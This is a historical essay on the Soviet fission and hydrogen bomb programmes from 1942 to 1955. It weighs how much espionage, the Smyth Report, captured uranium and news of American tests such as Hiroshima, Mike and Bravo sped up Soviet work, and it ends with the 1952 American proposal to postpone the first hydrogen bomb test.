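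It is less clear whether the spies supplied only the fact that natural uranium worked or also the layout of the lattice. If they supplied only the fact, the episode is a rare clear case of scientists solving a problem because they knew it had a solution. It is instead a case of scientists using stolen design information if the papers described the lattice. Ord's account favours the first reading but does not rule out the second.

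The speed of the Soviet discovery doesn't show whether outside news prompted it. In July 1939 Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard each saw that an even mixture was inefficient, and Szilard thought of the lattice within days. Good physicists who asked the right question could evidently answer it quickly without help. But the Germans did most of their experiments with layers of uranium, had no outside news to make them doubt that arrangement, and first tried a lattice in February 1945.

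Kurchatov read the intelligence himself and also set his laboratory's tasks, so he could have pointed colleagues towards the right arrangement without telling them why. Someone who honestly remembered finding the lattice might have been steered to it. The laboratory's first plan gives a little support to the view that its scientists found the lattice themselves. The plan included three reactors using natural uranium, one with ordinary water, one with graphite and one with heavy water, but ordinary water does not work with natural uranium. A team with a full description of a working reactor would have had less reason to work on the ordinary-water design than a team that knew only that some such reactor was possible.

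Whatever the spies supplied, the discovery of the lattice probably saved less time than its importance suggests, because the materials for a reactor were scarce. The first Soviet reactor, which started on 25 December 1946, needed 450 tonnes of graphite and nearly 50 tonnes of uranium. In 1943 the government's target for its uranium mine was four tonnes of uranium salts a year. At that rate, 50 tonnes would have taken more than twelve years. If the physicists had found the lattice in 1945 instead of 1943, they might still have started the reactor on the same day. The early discovery did let Kurchatov order the right materials sooner. A government resolution of April 1944 called for tens of tonnes of high-quality graphite and a workshop to make metallic uranium.

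### What changed in August 1945

Stalin discussed the bomb with the American ambassador, Averell Harriman, two days after Hiroshima. The Open University's *How did the USSR react to the bombing of Hiroshima?* reproduces the American record of the meeting. Stalin said his scientists considered it a very difficult problem and "had also tried to do it but had not succeeded". He added that the Germans and the British had got nowhere either. When he remarked that the work must have been very expensive, Harriman told him it had cost over two billion dollars. Harriman also said the Americans had known for certain that the bomb would work only a few days before President Truman told Stalin about it in July.

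Stalin's remarks to Harriman are poor evidence of what he believed. He spoke as if the Soviet attempt were over, although Kurchatov was then choosing a design for an industrial reactor, and he did not want to reveal how much his spies had told him about the British work. Harriman's answers may have been useful to Stalin, because they confirmed the cost and showed that the Americans had spent the money before they were sure of success.

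Stalin decided to make the bomb project a high-priority industrial effort in the days after Hiroshima, according to both Holloway and Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*. On 20 August 1945 the State Defence Committee set up a Special Committee under Beria to oversee all work on nuclear energy. A new government directorate under Boris Vannikov ran the industrial side and reported to the committee. Kurchatov received almost unlimited powers, according to Kovalchuk and colleagues, and Beria turned Kurchatov's requests into state orders. In December the government chose a site in the Urals for the first plutonium plant. The Physics Today history puts the workforce in the late 1940s at hundreds of thousands, including builders.

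Historians explain the decision in different ways. The publisher's description of Holloway's book connects it with the proof that "the bomb could be built". Kovalchuk and colleagues write that Soviet leaders expected their country to be the next target. Shamberg thinks that Stalin felt inferior without the weapon and feared blackmail or even attack. The end of the war also freed labour and materials that the army had been using. These changes all came within a few weeks, so the date of the decision fits each explanation equally well.

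The Soviet Union set up only a small laboratory in 1942, when German armies were deep inside its territory and it had reports of a German uranium project. It began building an industry in 1945, although its rival was now the United States, a recent ally with which it was not at war. Fear alone doesn't easily explain why the programme was far larger when the immediate danger was smaller. The comparison is only somewhat helpful, though, because the Soviet Union had hardly anything to spare in 1942, and the United States actually had a bomb in 1945.

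The earlier model shows that to tell whether proof was needed, we would need to know how likely the government already thought success was. Suppose that the laboratory costs 1, the factories cost 8, and a bomb is worth 10. A government that puts the chance of success at 0.3 expects a return of 3, so it pays for the laboratory but not the factories. If fear raises the value of a bomb to 14, the expected return is 4.2, still too little for the factories. Certainty that a bomb works, without any extra fear, raises the return to 10, which is enough to build them. But if intelligence had already raised the estimated chance of success to 0.6, fear would have been enough without proof, because the expected return would be 0.6 × 14, or 8.4.

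How much of the decision we can credit to the existence proof therefore depends on how confident Soviet leaders were in July 1945. They seem to have grown more confident since 1942. Beria had taken charge, design work on the industrial reactor was under way, and the Soviet authorities had made capturing German uranium a priority as their armies advanced. But nobody had started building the plants. Before Hiroshima, Stalin seems to have been willing to prepare for an industrial programme but not to pay for one, though he might have agreed to pay within a year or two anyway.

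The fear that the bomb caused in August 1945 depended partly on the proof that it could work. Stalin had dismissed the first reports of foreign bomb projects because he did not think such a bomb possible, and people don't fear a weapon they believe is impossible. We therefore can't simply add the effects of proof and fear together as if they were separate causes.

### Stolen designs, a published history and scarce ore

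The most important Soviet spies in the American project were Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, and Ted Hall, an American who offered to spy at 19. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* estimates that Soviet spies took about 10,000 pages of technical material in total, including methods of separating uranium, plans of the Oak Ridge plant and the design of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union received that design from two separate spies and copied it for its first test.

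Receiving the design from two sources helped to persuade the project's leaders that the FBI had not planted it. The leaders had reason to expect that they would be executed if the first test failed. Fear of punishment had discouraged German physicists from proposing a large programme. In the Soviet Union, the government had ordered the bomb, and it was dangerous to depart from a design that was known to work.

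The bomb dropped on Nagasaki was the one that the Soviet designers copied, so its explosion showed that the design in the stolen drawings worked. The drawings alone could not have shown this, so the explosion made them more valuable. The historian Michael Gordin, whom the study quotes, records that Stalin chose to follow the American path as closely as possible because he thought it the fastest and most reliable. He could judge it reliable only because it had already succeeded.

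The plutonium design also suited Soviet ore. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore. The simpler type of bomb needs uranium-235, and extracting enough of it from low-grade Soviet ore would have been slow and expensive, but that ore was adequate for making plutonium. The spies therefore undermined the Allies' attempt to prevent a Soviet bomb through control of the ore supply.

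Uranium captured in Germany also helped. Ord reports Kurchatov's estimate that it brought forward the start of the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year. This help came from material rather than ideas or secrets, though the Soviet Union would not have searched for uranium in Germany if it had thought fission useless.

The Smyth Report explained the general methods of the American project but left out the design of the plutonium bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted a clear line between what former employees could and could not discuss. Gordin thinks Groves's critics had the better argument, because knowing the general outline of a successful programme saves time. He says the Soviets used the report as a guide to separation methods, a checklist of problems and a primer for the thousands of engineers new to the subject. The last use may have mattered most, since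 secret intelligence could not be used to train so many people. Ord thinks the Soviet project's leaders learned little from the report, which mainly confirmed what their spies had sent.

He describes one exception, a sentence in the first edition about reactor poisoning, in which products of fission absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The Americans noticed that the sentence revealed too much and removed it from the second edition. Soviet readers later compared the two editions sentence by sentence, found the deletion and realised that the problem was important. Flerov had similarly drawn a conclusion from missing journal articles, but the deletion was more informative because it singled out one sentence, while the missing articles covered a whole field.

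### Estimates of the time that espionage saved

The Soviet Union could not test a plutonium bomb until it had enough plutonium, however early the design was ready. The industrial reactor reached its planned output in June 1948, the plant that separated the plutonium opened that December, and the plant that turned it into metal followed in February 1949. By the middle of 1949 there was enough plutonium for one bomb, which was tested on 29 August. The stolen design could have brought the test forward only if a Soviet design would not have been ready by mid-1949. Stolen information about reactors and chemical plants could have helped more directly, by making the plutonium available sooner.

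Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence from the American project, which implies that the intelligence saved two or three years. Kovalchuk and colleagues, writing for the institute that Kurchatov founded, estimate that it saved about a year. They have some reason to favour the scientists over the spies, just as retired intelligence officers have reason to favour the spies. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that spying probably sped up the programme, but that the Soviet Union would have succeeded within a few years anyway.

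Gordin doubts that the stolen data saved time at all, because Soviet scientists had to check it. They could not assume that a figure was genuine or that a spy had copied it correctly, and most of them did not know where it came from. Kovalchuk and colleagues partly agree, writing that the intelligence would have been useless without calculations by Soviet physicists. However, checking an answer is usually quicker than finding one. Gordin's objection seems strongest for measurements, which must be repeated to be verified, and weakest for the choice of method, because scientists checking a choice between four methods may need to test only one.

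After the collapse of the Soviet Union, the chief designer, Yuli Khariton, acknowledged that the first Soviet bomb was a copy and explained that the project could not risk a failure. His team was also working on its own design, which was lighter and more powerful, and tested it successfully in 1951. That date is often taken as an estimate of when a Soviet bomb would have appeared without spies, and it agrees with the earlier end of Holloway's range. The estimate is uncertain because the team might have finished sooner if it had not had to build the copy first, or later if it had not learned so much from building it.

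| What would have been missing | Estimated time saved | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All intelligence from the American project | 2 to 3 years | Holloway |
| Foreign intelligence | About 1 year | Kovalchuk and colleagues |
| Stolen data that needed checking | Possibly none | Gordin |
| Captured German uranium | About 1 year, for the first plutonium reactor | Kurchatov, as reported by Ord |
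| The knowledge that a bomb works | No estimate | – |

We can't add these figures up. Saving a year on a reactor and a year on a bomb design brings the test forward by less than two years if the work goes on at the same time. The last row is empty because the other rows all compare histories in which Hiroshima was bombed. In Holloway's scenario without spies, Soviet leaders still learn in August 1945 that a bomb works, and Stalin still sets up the Special Committee. The news shortens the programme in both histories, so the difference between their test dates doesn't include the time it saved.

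Western forecasts have the same limitation. Kovalchuk and colleagues write that foreign intelligence agencies did not expect a Soviet bomb before 1955, and the foreword to Shamberg's study describes the 1949 test as at least five years too early for Western comfort. Feasibility knowledge does not account for this difference, because the forecasters knew that Moscow had heard about Hiroshima and their forecasts already allowed for it. They missed the extent of the spying, the German uranium and how much labour Stalin would commit.

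### What bounds the dates allow

To estimate how much knowing that a bomb was possible sped up the Soviet programme, we have to imagine that the Americans built the bomb but neither used nor announced it, while the spies stayed where they were. The use and announcement of the bomb could have saved the Soviets almost no time. Fuchs and Hall were at Los Alamos and could have told Moscow that the New Mexico test had succeeded, and Stalin might have believed them and ordered the same factories in the same autumn.

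Stalin might also have hesitated again. The British conclusion that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in September 1941, but he didn't commit Soviet industry to building one until August 1945. Doubt and war together had held up the full programme for nearly four years. Another delay of that length would have put the first test in 1953. The delay would probably have been shorter, because the war was over, Kurchatov had a working laboratory and a reactor design, and Beria was already in charge. But a government that remained unconvinced could have waited even longer.

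The lower half of this range of zero to four years is more plausible. The United States would have had difficulty hiding a bomb from a government with several agents inside the project. By the time the bombing of Japan made the weapon public, most of the remaining Soviet work was mining, building and processing, which the news did not speed up. The Soviet Union still took four years from creating the Special Committee to testing a bomb, about a year longer than the United States took after committing fully in September 1942.

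## The Soviet hydrogen bomb, 1945 to 1955

On 22 September 1945, a month after Stalin set up the Special Committee, the physicist Yakov Frenkel wrote to Kurchatov suggesting a more powerful kind of bomb, which would use the heat of a fission explosion to fuse light nuclei, as happens in stars. Frenkel got the temperature wrong and thought that lead would split like uranium. Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* nevertheless identifies Frenkel's memo as the first documented Soviet suggestion of a hydrogen bomb. Goncharov helped to design the bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1955, and in 1996 he published a history of the work based largely on official documents. He notes that Frenkel could not have known that Kurchatov already had spies' reports of American research on the same idea.

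Hiroshima proved to Soviet leaders that a fission bomb was possible, and their spies gave them a working design. They had no such proof for the hydrogen bomb until November 1952, because nobody had built one, and the design their spies obtained did not work. This difference makes the effect of news somewhat easier to separate from the effect of stolen plans.

### Stolen plans for a bomb that would not work

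The classical Super was a cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. A fission bomb would heat part of the deuterium until its nuclei fused, and the heat from fusion would spread the reaction through the rest. Soviet intelligence obtained parts of the theory in September 1945.

The general idea was public within weeks. On 19 October the London *Times* reported a speech in which Mark Oliphant, who had carried the British results to Washington in 1941, said it was now possible to make a bomb a hundred times as powerful as those dropped on Japan. Beria had a Soviet emissary, Yakov Terletskii, ask Niels Bohr about it in Copenhagen that November. Bohr replied that he believed a superbomb made of some new substance was "unreal". According to Goncharov, Bohr's answer strengthened the Soviet project leaders' view that they should put everything into the fission bomb, though it did not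 persuade them to dismiss the American work. In December a technical council heard a report on fusion from the physicist Yakov Zel'dovich and approved only some measurements. Zel'dovich and a few theorists began studying the problem in June 1946.

Klaus Fuchs, by then back in Britain, met the Soviet intelligence officer Aleksandr Feklisov in London in September 1947. The first of Feklisov's ten questions was about the superbomb. Fuchs said that Enrico Fermi and Edward Teller had in effect proved by early 1946 that it would work. On 13 March 1948 Fuchs handed over a detailed description of the classical Super, with graphs, measurements and a new system for igniting the fuel. The calculations covered ignition but assumed that the reaction would then spread through the main body of deuterium.

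A translation reached Stalin, Vyacheslav Molotov and Beria on 20 April. They took it as evidence that the Americans might be making great progress, and on 10 June the government ordered its physicists to find out whether such a bomb was possible. The orders created a new theoretical group under Igor Tamm at the Physics Institute in Moscow and granted one of its members, Andrei Sakharov, a room of his own.

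*The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) uses a secret history that Hans Bethe wrote for US officials in 1952 to explain how American calculations in 1950 ruled out the classical Super. Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett calculated that igniting it would take enormous quantities of tritium, a form of hydrogen that reactors could make only by producing less plutonium. Ulam and Fermi then found that even if the fuel ignited, it would probably lose heat faster than it produced it. Bethe concluded that "every important point of the 1946 thermonuclear program had been wrong". Fuchs told the Soviets about the early hopes for the Super, but he had left Los Alamos in June 1946 and knew nothing of these results.

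Bethe thought the Soviets would have wasted a great deal of effort if they had relied on Fuchs. To some extent they did waste effort, working on their version of the classical Super, which they called the Tube, until December 1953, about three years after the American calculations. By then theorists at five institutes had contributed to the results that ruled it out.

The 1948 papers did contain one very valuable idea, a new ignition system in which radiation from the fission bomb compressed a small quantity of fuel, which was meant to set off the rest. American physicists developed this system for a test they were preparing, and Teller extrapolated from it when he and Ulam found the two-stage design in early 1951. Soviet physicists had the same idea on file but made little use of it. Goncharov, in *The Race Accelerates*, explains this using a December 1950 report by Yuli Khariton, the chief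 designer. Another method of ignition looked simpler, so the radiation system became a backup that nobody analysed.

Sakharov worked in a group that had no permission to read the stolen papers. In the autumn of 1948, while checking Zel'dovich's calculations, he thought of surrounding a fission bomb with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel. Teller had already proposed something similar, but Goncharov considers Sakharov's idea independent. Vitaly Ginzburg, also in the group, suggested a solid fuel containing lithium, which the Soviet designers later used instead of liquid deuterium.

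In March 1949 Khariton asked Beria to let Tamm see stolen measurements of one fusion reaction. Beria's officials objected to showing the documents to "extra" people, but on 27 April they sent Tamm the figures without saying where they came from. The American journal *Physical Review* had published similar figures in its 15 April issue, so secrecy inside the Soviet project had kept the data from Tamm's group until about the time they became public. The stolen papers still mattered to the layered design, because without them the government might not have put Sakharov to work on fusion in 1948.

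### Truman's announcement of January 1950

On 31 January 1950 President Truman announced that the United States would continue its work on the hydrogen bomb. Like the intelligence of 1942, the announcement showed only that a capable government thought a weapon worth pursuing. It did not prove that a hydrogen bomb was possible, because the Americans had no working design. Anyone who took it as evidence that the bomb was feasible would have been relying on American confidence in the classical Super design, and calculations destroyed that confidence within months.

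The announcement nevertheless had a quick and visible effect. In 1948 Soviet physicists had orders only to check whether a hydrogen bomb was possible. By mid-1949 officials had recommendations for a larger effort, but the papers by Goncharov and his colleagues show no decision to build the bomb during the rest of that year.

Soviet leaders put off deciding on the hydrogen bomb until Truman announced in January 1950 that the United States would continue work on one. The Special Committee discussed the weapon within four days, and on 26 February the Council of Ministers ordered work on both the layered design and the Tube. It wanted a test of a layered model in June 1952 and a full-size bomb with the force of a million tons of TNT by 1954.

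In the earlier model, the announcement mainly had a threat effect: it raised V, the value of having the weapon, because a rival might soon have it. It may also have slightly raised p, the belief that the weapon was feasible. It is hard to say how much time the announcement saved. Soviet leaders had waited more than half a year and might have waited longer. But the fission test of August 1949 had already met the most urgent demand on their physicists, so they could well have made the same decision later in 1950 even without the announcement.

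The discovery of the theft of plans for the classical Super alarmed Washington, just as the plans themselves had alarmed Moscow in 1948, although the design could not work. Fuchs signed his confession in London four days before Truman's announcement, and Hirsch and Mathews write that the case definitely influenced Truman's decision six weeks later to order an all-out programme.

### Mike and the layered design

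The United States exploded Mike, its first two-stage device, on 1 November 1952. The explosion had a force of about ten megatons (ten million tons of TNT) and was the first proof that a large hydrogen bomb was possible. A month later Beria sent Kurchatov a memo about the layered design. He wrote that certain data suggested the Americans had tested devices "of this type", and he told Kurchatov to ensure that the laboratory made every effort to finish its own.

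Mike's design differed from that of the bomb Soviet physicists were building, but Beria apparently assumed the two were similar. He had learned only that a hydrogen bomb worked, which gave him no reason to look for a different design. The news did not obviously speed up work on the existing design either. In December 1951 the government had already moved the test to March 1953, and the designers missed that date by five months. Beria's pressure may have prevented a longer delay, but Goncharov's chronology does not show that it did.

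On 8 August 1953 the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, announced that the Americans no longer had a monopoly on the hydrogen bomb. Nobody yet knew whether the Soviet bomb would work, because it was first tested four days later, according to the Nuclear Museum. It exploded with a force of about 400,000 tons of TNT, some thirty times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The physicists had predicted 300,000 tons, give or take 100,000. Unlike the American device Mike, the bomb was small enough for an aircraft to carry.

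Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Response* explains that the layered design limited how much fusion fuel the bomb could hold, and therefore the size of the explosion. The designers compressed the layers with ordinary explosives, and they gradually found that this method could not produce far more energy. Sakharov was slow to accept this. After the test he proposed a much more powerful version, and the government ordered its development on 20 November 1953. This was more than a year after Mike, and official Soviet policy was still to enlarge a type of bomb that the Americans had not needed. Goncharov calls the proposal imprudent and thinks that the order distracted the theorists.

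### Bravo and the turn to two stages

Sakharov touched on the two-stage principle as early as January 1949, when he suggested using an additional plutonium charge to compress the layers. He did not return to it for five years. In 1952 his colleague Viktor Davidenko began urging the theorists to take up the idea, and the search for a two-stage design began before the Mike test. The plan that Zel'dovich's group drew up in January 1953 included a study of such a design.

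The decision in December 1953 to abandon the Tube freed the theorists for other work, and Goncharov considers it the pivotal event in the turn to two stages. On 14 January 1954 Zel'dovich and Sakharov sent Khariton a sketch of a two-stage bomb, in which hot gases from a fission explosion would compress the fusion fuel. They noticed that much of the energy would at first take the form of radiation, but they left this brief phase out of their analysis. Their colleagues doubted that the scheme would work, and the difficulties had drained the theorists' enthusiasm.

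On 1 March 1954 the United States' Bravo test yielded about 15 megatons, nearly forty times as much as the Soviet bomb tested the previous August. Reports of its power reached the Soviet designers. By Goncharov's account, they concluded that the Americans had an effective method of building very large bombs. They ruled out a form of the Tube, which they had just shown to be impossible, and a single-stage layered bomb, which could not be so powerful, so only a two-stage bomb was left. They went back over everything they knew, and in March and April they found that radiation from the fission bomb could compress the fuel.

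The same reasoning would have been much weaker after Mike, because the physicists had not yet ruled out the alternatives:

| | January 1950 | November 1952 | March 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Tube (classical Super) | About to receive government backing | Still under study | Abandoned |
| Single-stage layered bomb | About to receive government backing | In development | Tested, but a much larger version looked unpromising |
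| Two-stage bomb | Sakharov had mentioned the principle | Search just beginning | Sketched, but without a convincing way to compress the fuel |

In the earlier example of four candidate designs, the informed team can be certain of the last one once the other three have failed. Bravo could give the Soviet physicists the same certainty only because their own calculations had eliminated the other candidates. They still had to find the mechanism, because they could know that a two-stage bomb worked without knowing to use radiation.

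The size of the explosion mattered as well as the fact of it. A report that the Americans had tested a hydrogen bomb equivalent to a few hundred thousand tons of TNT would have been compatible with a layered design. Goncharov notes that American physicists' predictions for the 1954 tests were out by a factor of two or more. But even at well under half its actual power, Bravo would have been more than ten times as powerful as the Soviet bomb of 1953, so the inference that it was not a layered design did not depend on the American mistake.

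Goncharov's account of the reasoning is persuasive, but he wrote it more than forty years later and had worked on the bomb himself. He also says the work moved too fast in those weeks for anyone to record who thought of what. The one document he cites from the period is a report of 6 August 1954 by Sakharov and Yuri Romanov. In the passage he quotes, they credit the new principles to a team effort and name Zel'dovich, Yurii Trutnev and Sakharov, but do not mention Bravo. The documents show that the search for a two-stage design began before Bravo and succeeded soon after it, but the claim that Bravo helped it succeed rests on the recollections of people who were there.

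The laboratory decided in December 1954 to build a two-stage bomb and finished its technical specifications on 3 February 1955. On 22 November 1955 an aircraft dropped the bomb over the Semipalatinsk test site. Although this was their first two-stage device, the designers were confident enough in their calculations to halve its power to protect people living nearby. It still exploded in the megaton range. The solid lithium fuel and the methods of calculation they had developed for the layered bomb helped them build it.

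### Did Mike's fallout give the secret away?

Soviet designers might also have learned from the American tests by analysing the radioactive particles they left in the air. Mike's debris contained unusually heavy elements, which form when uranium absorbs many neutrons in quick succession. Hirsch and Mathews argued that a competent scientist could tell from these elements that the fusion fuel had been compressed far more strongly than ordinary explosives would allow. Bethe told them that this was the "key to the whole business". Hirsch and Mathews concluded that the Americans may well have given away the essential secret by testing Mike, as some US advisers had feared when they urged a delay.

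Bethe had several reasons for thinking so. He believed the Americans had made their discovery through a series of accidents, so it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if Soviet physicists had taken a similar course unaided. He thought the three years from Mike to the Soviet test of 1955 were about the time needed to study the debris and build a bomb. British scientists had told him that they themselves got the idea from Soviet debris. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, also thought it "very probable" that the Soviet bomb would have come much later if the Americans had not tested theirs.

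Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed* reports that Bethe instantly said yes when Hirsch and his co-author first asked him whether the fallout could have tipped off the Soviets. Hirsch thought it was as though Bethe had been waiting 35 years for the question. But Bethe also said he could not prove it. The two men's evidence showed that the information was available, but they acknowledged that they did not know whether Soviet scientists had used the debris. *The radioactive signature of the hydrogen bomb* (De Geer, 1991) notes that people had long supposed that careful analysis of debris could reveal the American invention.

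A Soviet physics journal printed a translation of the article in 1991 in the hope that the country's weapon designers would respond. They did so five years later, after officials had lifted some restrictions on what they could publish. In *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb*, Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov (1996) replied that Soviet collection of debris was not good enough at the time to have given the secret away. Khariton was in a position to know, as the laboratory's scientific leader from 1946 to 1992, but he also had a reputation to defend.

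The chronology supports him, because the Soviet theorists acted as though they did not know how Mike worked. If they had learned from its debris that Mike used strong compression, the government would have had little reason in November 1953 to order a larger bomb that relied on ordinary explosives. Zel'dovich and Sakharov would also have been more confident in their sketch of January 1954.

In any case, debris could have supplied only part of what the Soviet physicists lacked. Sakharov had thought in 1949 of compressing the fuel with a second nuclear charge, but he and his colleagues lacked a good way to do it. The heavy elements that Hirsch and Mathews describe are evidence of strong compression, but they do not show that radiation caused it. An analysis of Mike's debris might have persuaded the Soviet physicists to take two-stage designs seriously a year earlier, which would have been valuable,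 but they would still have had to find the mechanism.

Bethe's argument from coincidence looks weaker now that the contents of Fuchs's 1948 papers are known. Hirsch and Mathews described Fuchs's hydrogen bomb secrets as worse than worthless, but the papers included the idea of compressing a small amount of fuel with radiation, so both countries had it. Two groups extending the same idea is less of a coincidence than each group inventing it. Zel'dovich had permission to read the papers, so he may have remembered this part of them in the spring of 1954. Goncharov says only that the physicists drew on all the available information. If they did go back to the papers, they had learned from the Bravo test that design information they had held for six years was valuable.

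Soviet scientists studied the American tests of 1954 in *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshal Islands*, a report by the Measurement Lab of the USSR Academy of Science dated 28 February 1955, which also draws conclusions about Mike. By then the designers had completed the specifications for their own two-stage bomb, so the report came too late to give them the idea. Earlier results from Bravo's debris could have reached them informally, but this differs from Hirsch and Mathews's proposal, which was about Mike's debris.

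Another theory is that an unknown spy at Los Alamos gave the Soviets the secret. *Did a spy at Los Alamos give Soviets the H-bomb?* (Bend Bulletin, 2009) reports this claim from a book, *The Nuclear Express*, and says historians found the case sketchy but worth investigating. A leak soon after the American discovery of 1951 is hard to reconcile with the Soviet work of the next three years. A leak in early 1954 would fit the dates, but so would independent discovery, which is how *The spark of the Super* (Chadwick, 2026) describes the Soviet progress.

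### How much time Bravo could have saved

Both countries went through the same steps, the Americans without an existence proof and the Soviets with one:

| Step | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations ruled out the classical Super | During 1950 | By December 1953 |
| Physicists found the two-stage radiation design | Early 1951 | March to April 1954 |
| First two-stage test | November 1952 | November 1955 |

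Teller and Ulam wrote up their idea on 9 March 1951, a little under 20 months before the Mike test. The Soviet programme took about the same time from idea to test, so it was three years behind the United States at both points. News of the Bravo test therefore seems to have saved little or no time in construction, and any time it did save was in the search for the design.

The search for the radiation mechanism was already short. Soviet physicists found it about four months after deciding to abandon the Tube, and less than two months after Bravo. The Americans also needed only months to replace the classical Super after it failed, although nobody had shown them that a hydrogen bomb was possible. Good physicists apparently didn't need that proof to find the right design quickly once they had given up the wrong one.

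Without Bravo, the Soviet theorists might also have given up. They were losing heart in January 1954. Bethe wrote that the calculations of 1950 would have led nearly every scientist to abandon the hydrogen bomb, and the American programme continued partly because Teller was so determined. The Soviet theorists might instead have noticed the importance of radiation within weeks anyway, since they had already mentioned it in their memo, or they might have spent another year on the larger single-stage bomb, which the government did not postpone until July 1955. A saving of anything from a few weeks to a year or so seems plausible, but Goncharov gives no estimate, and the answer depends on what a few theorists would have thought of next.

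The prediction that knowing a weapon was possible would help more with the hydrogen bomb than with the fission bomb holds in the Soviet case only for the Bravo test. The Mike test had already proved that a hydrogen bomb could work, but Soviet physicists had other designs to try, and Beria mistook Mike for one of those designs. If the physicists had ruled out the Tube and the larger layered bomb by November 1952, and had learned how powerful Mike was, they could have concluded from it what they concluded from Bravo 16 months later.

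## The American proposal to postpone the first hydrogen bomb test

Before anyone had exploded a hydrogen bomb, two groups of American advisers considered how a successful test would affect the Soviet programme. In 1949 the General Advisory Committee opposed developing the weapon, and in 1952 a panel of consultants to the State Department proposed postponing the Mike test. Robert Oppenheimer chaired both groups. Franck and colleagues had raised a similar question about the fission bomb in 1945, but they had no official role in the decision.

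### The committee's report of October 1949

The Soviet fission test of August 1949 led to calls in Washington for an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that ran the American weapons programme, asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, about the proposal. The General Advisory Committee (1949) replied on 30 October, and none of the eight members present supported an all-out effort.

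They thought that "an imaginative and concerted attack" had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. It took three, using a design that nobody had yet thought of. Neither more theory nor any experiment short of a full test would show whether the bomb was possible. The United States would have to explode one, and other countries would probably notice.

Six of the eight advisers, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unqualified commitment not to build the weapon. They wrote that mankind would be "far better off not to have a demonstration of the feasibility" of it until the climate of world opinion changed. They thought it far from certain that the Soviet Union would have a hydrogen bomb within a decade, and did not expect American work to deter the Soviets from trying. If the Soviets did use one, the advisers argued, the United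 States could retaliate to comparable effect with its fission bombs. In the earlier model, the six put p, the chance of success, above one half, but opposed building the weapon because they thought V, the value of having it, was negative. They believed it could only slaughter civilians and that owning it would turn world opinion against the United States.

The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi also called the weapon evil, but they wanted American restraint to depend on the Soviet response. They proposed that the president invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought existing instruments would very probably detect a test by another power, even without inspectors.

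The whole committee wanted to declassify enough for a public statement. The statement could mention that deuterium would supply most of the energy, but need not discuss how to ignite it. The members were thus willing to confirm an idea that had been in the newspapers since 1945, but not to reveal design information or conduct a demonstration.

McGeorge Bundy, later national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed the government's decision in the New York Review of Books in 1982. Three of the five atomic energy commissioners opposed the Super. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, could not see why American restraint would lead the Soviets to hold back, and Bundy thinks Oppenheimer and Conant never gave a solid reason for expecting it. Acheson concluded that the country had to find out whether the weapon was feasible. He also recognised that a successful demonstration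 would soon lead to production, so a test would put pressure on the American government as well as on the Soviet Union.

At the final meeting, which lasted seven minutes, Truman asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. Everyone nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. Nobody present knew how to build one, or whether the Americans could.

### The panel's case for delay

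By 1952 Los Alamos had the two-stage design and was preparing to test it on 1 November, three days before a presidential election. That spring the State Department assembled a panel of consultants to look for new approaches to disarmament. The department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list the members as Oppenheimer, Joseph Johnson of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, John Dickey of Dartmouth College, Allen Dulles of the CIA and Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American military science during the war. Bundy became the panel's secretary. In May the members agreed to propose postponing the test, and they later explained why in a paper on its timing.

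One reason for the proposal was that the Soviet Union would learn from the test. Oppenheimer later recalled, in testimony that Hirsch and Mathews quote, that the panel expected the Soviets to "get a lot of information out of it". Bush also thought the test would help the Soviet programme. Soviet physicists would learn that a large hydrogen bomb was possible, and they might learn something about the method from the debris.

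The panel also wanted to leave time for an agreement with Moscow not to test. According to Bundy, this looked more practical than earlier disarmament plans, which the Soviet Union had rejected partly because they required inspectors on its territory. Each side could watch for tests from outside the other's territory, which is how the Americans had detected the Soviet fission test in 1949. Neither government could be sure that it had a hydrogen bomb without testing one, so a ban on tests would in practice ban the weapon, while allowing theoretical work to continue.

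Such an agreement had to come before the first test. Once Mike succeeded, the United States would know that its design worked, and a ban would require the Soviet Union to accept permanent inferiority. Bush had seen this by early 1952 and made the argument privately to Acheson.

At the panel's June 1952 meeting, one member remarked that governments could destroy their atomic bombs but not the knowledge that such bombs could be built. He argued that somebody would build them again in any long war. Nobody yet knew that a hydrogen bomb could be built, so for a few more months it was still possible to prevent governments from finding out.

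### What a test would do to Soviet work

The panel's outside experts disagreed about the Soviet reaction. The minutes of the June meeting, enclosed with *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy* (Bundy, 1952), do not name the guests. A specialist on the Soviet Union saw no reason to delay larger American weapons, because Moscow would clearly develop them anyway. He also thought that Soviet leaders had underestimated the power of atomic weapons after the war, and would negotiate seriously about arms only when persuaded by "the facts of modern physics" and Western strength. On this view, a demonstration might even help disarmament.

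A scientific guest replied that American success would greatly stimulate the Soviet programme. He thought the Soviet Union might not have gone ahead without it, because the hydrogen bomb was a weapon of horror and might be of little use in deciding a war. His argument was mainly about the threat effect, since it would hold even if Moscow already believed the bomb was possible.

Soviet documents support the specialist on this point. The Soviet Union had been building a hydrogen bomb since 1950, though the American advisers could not have known this. Bethe (1954) was still unsure whether a Soviet hydrogen bomb programme had begun by 1949, and considered both conclusions equally justified. The scientific guest could still have been right that a test would stimulate Soviet work on a more powerful design. Bundy warned Dulles that the minutes made the panel's discussions look more definite than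 they had been.

### The case for testing

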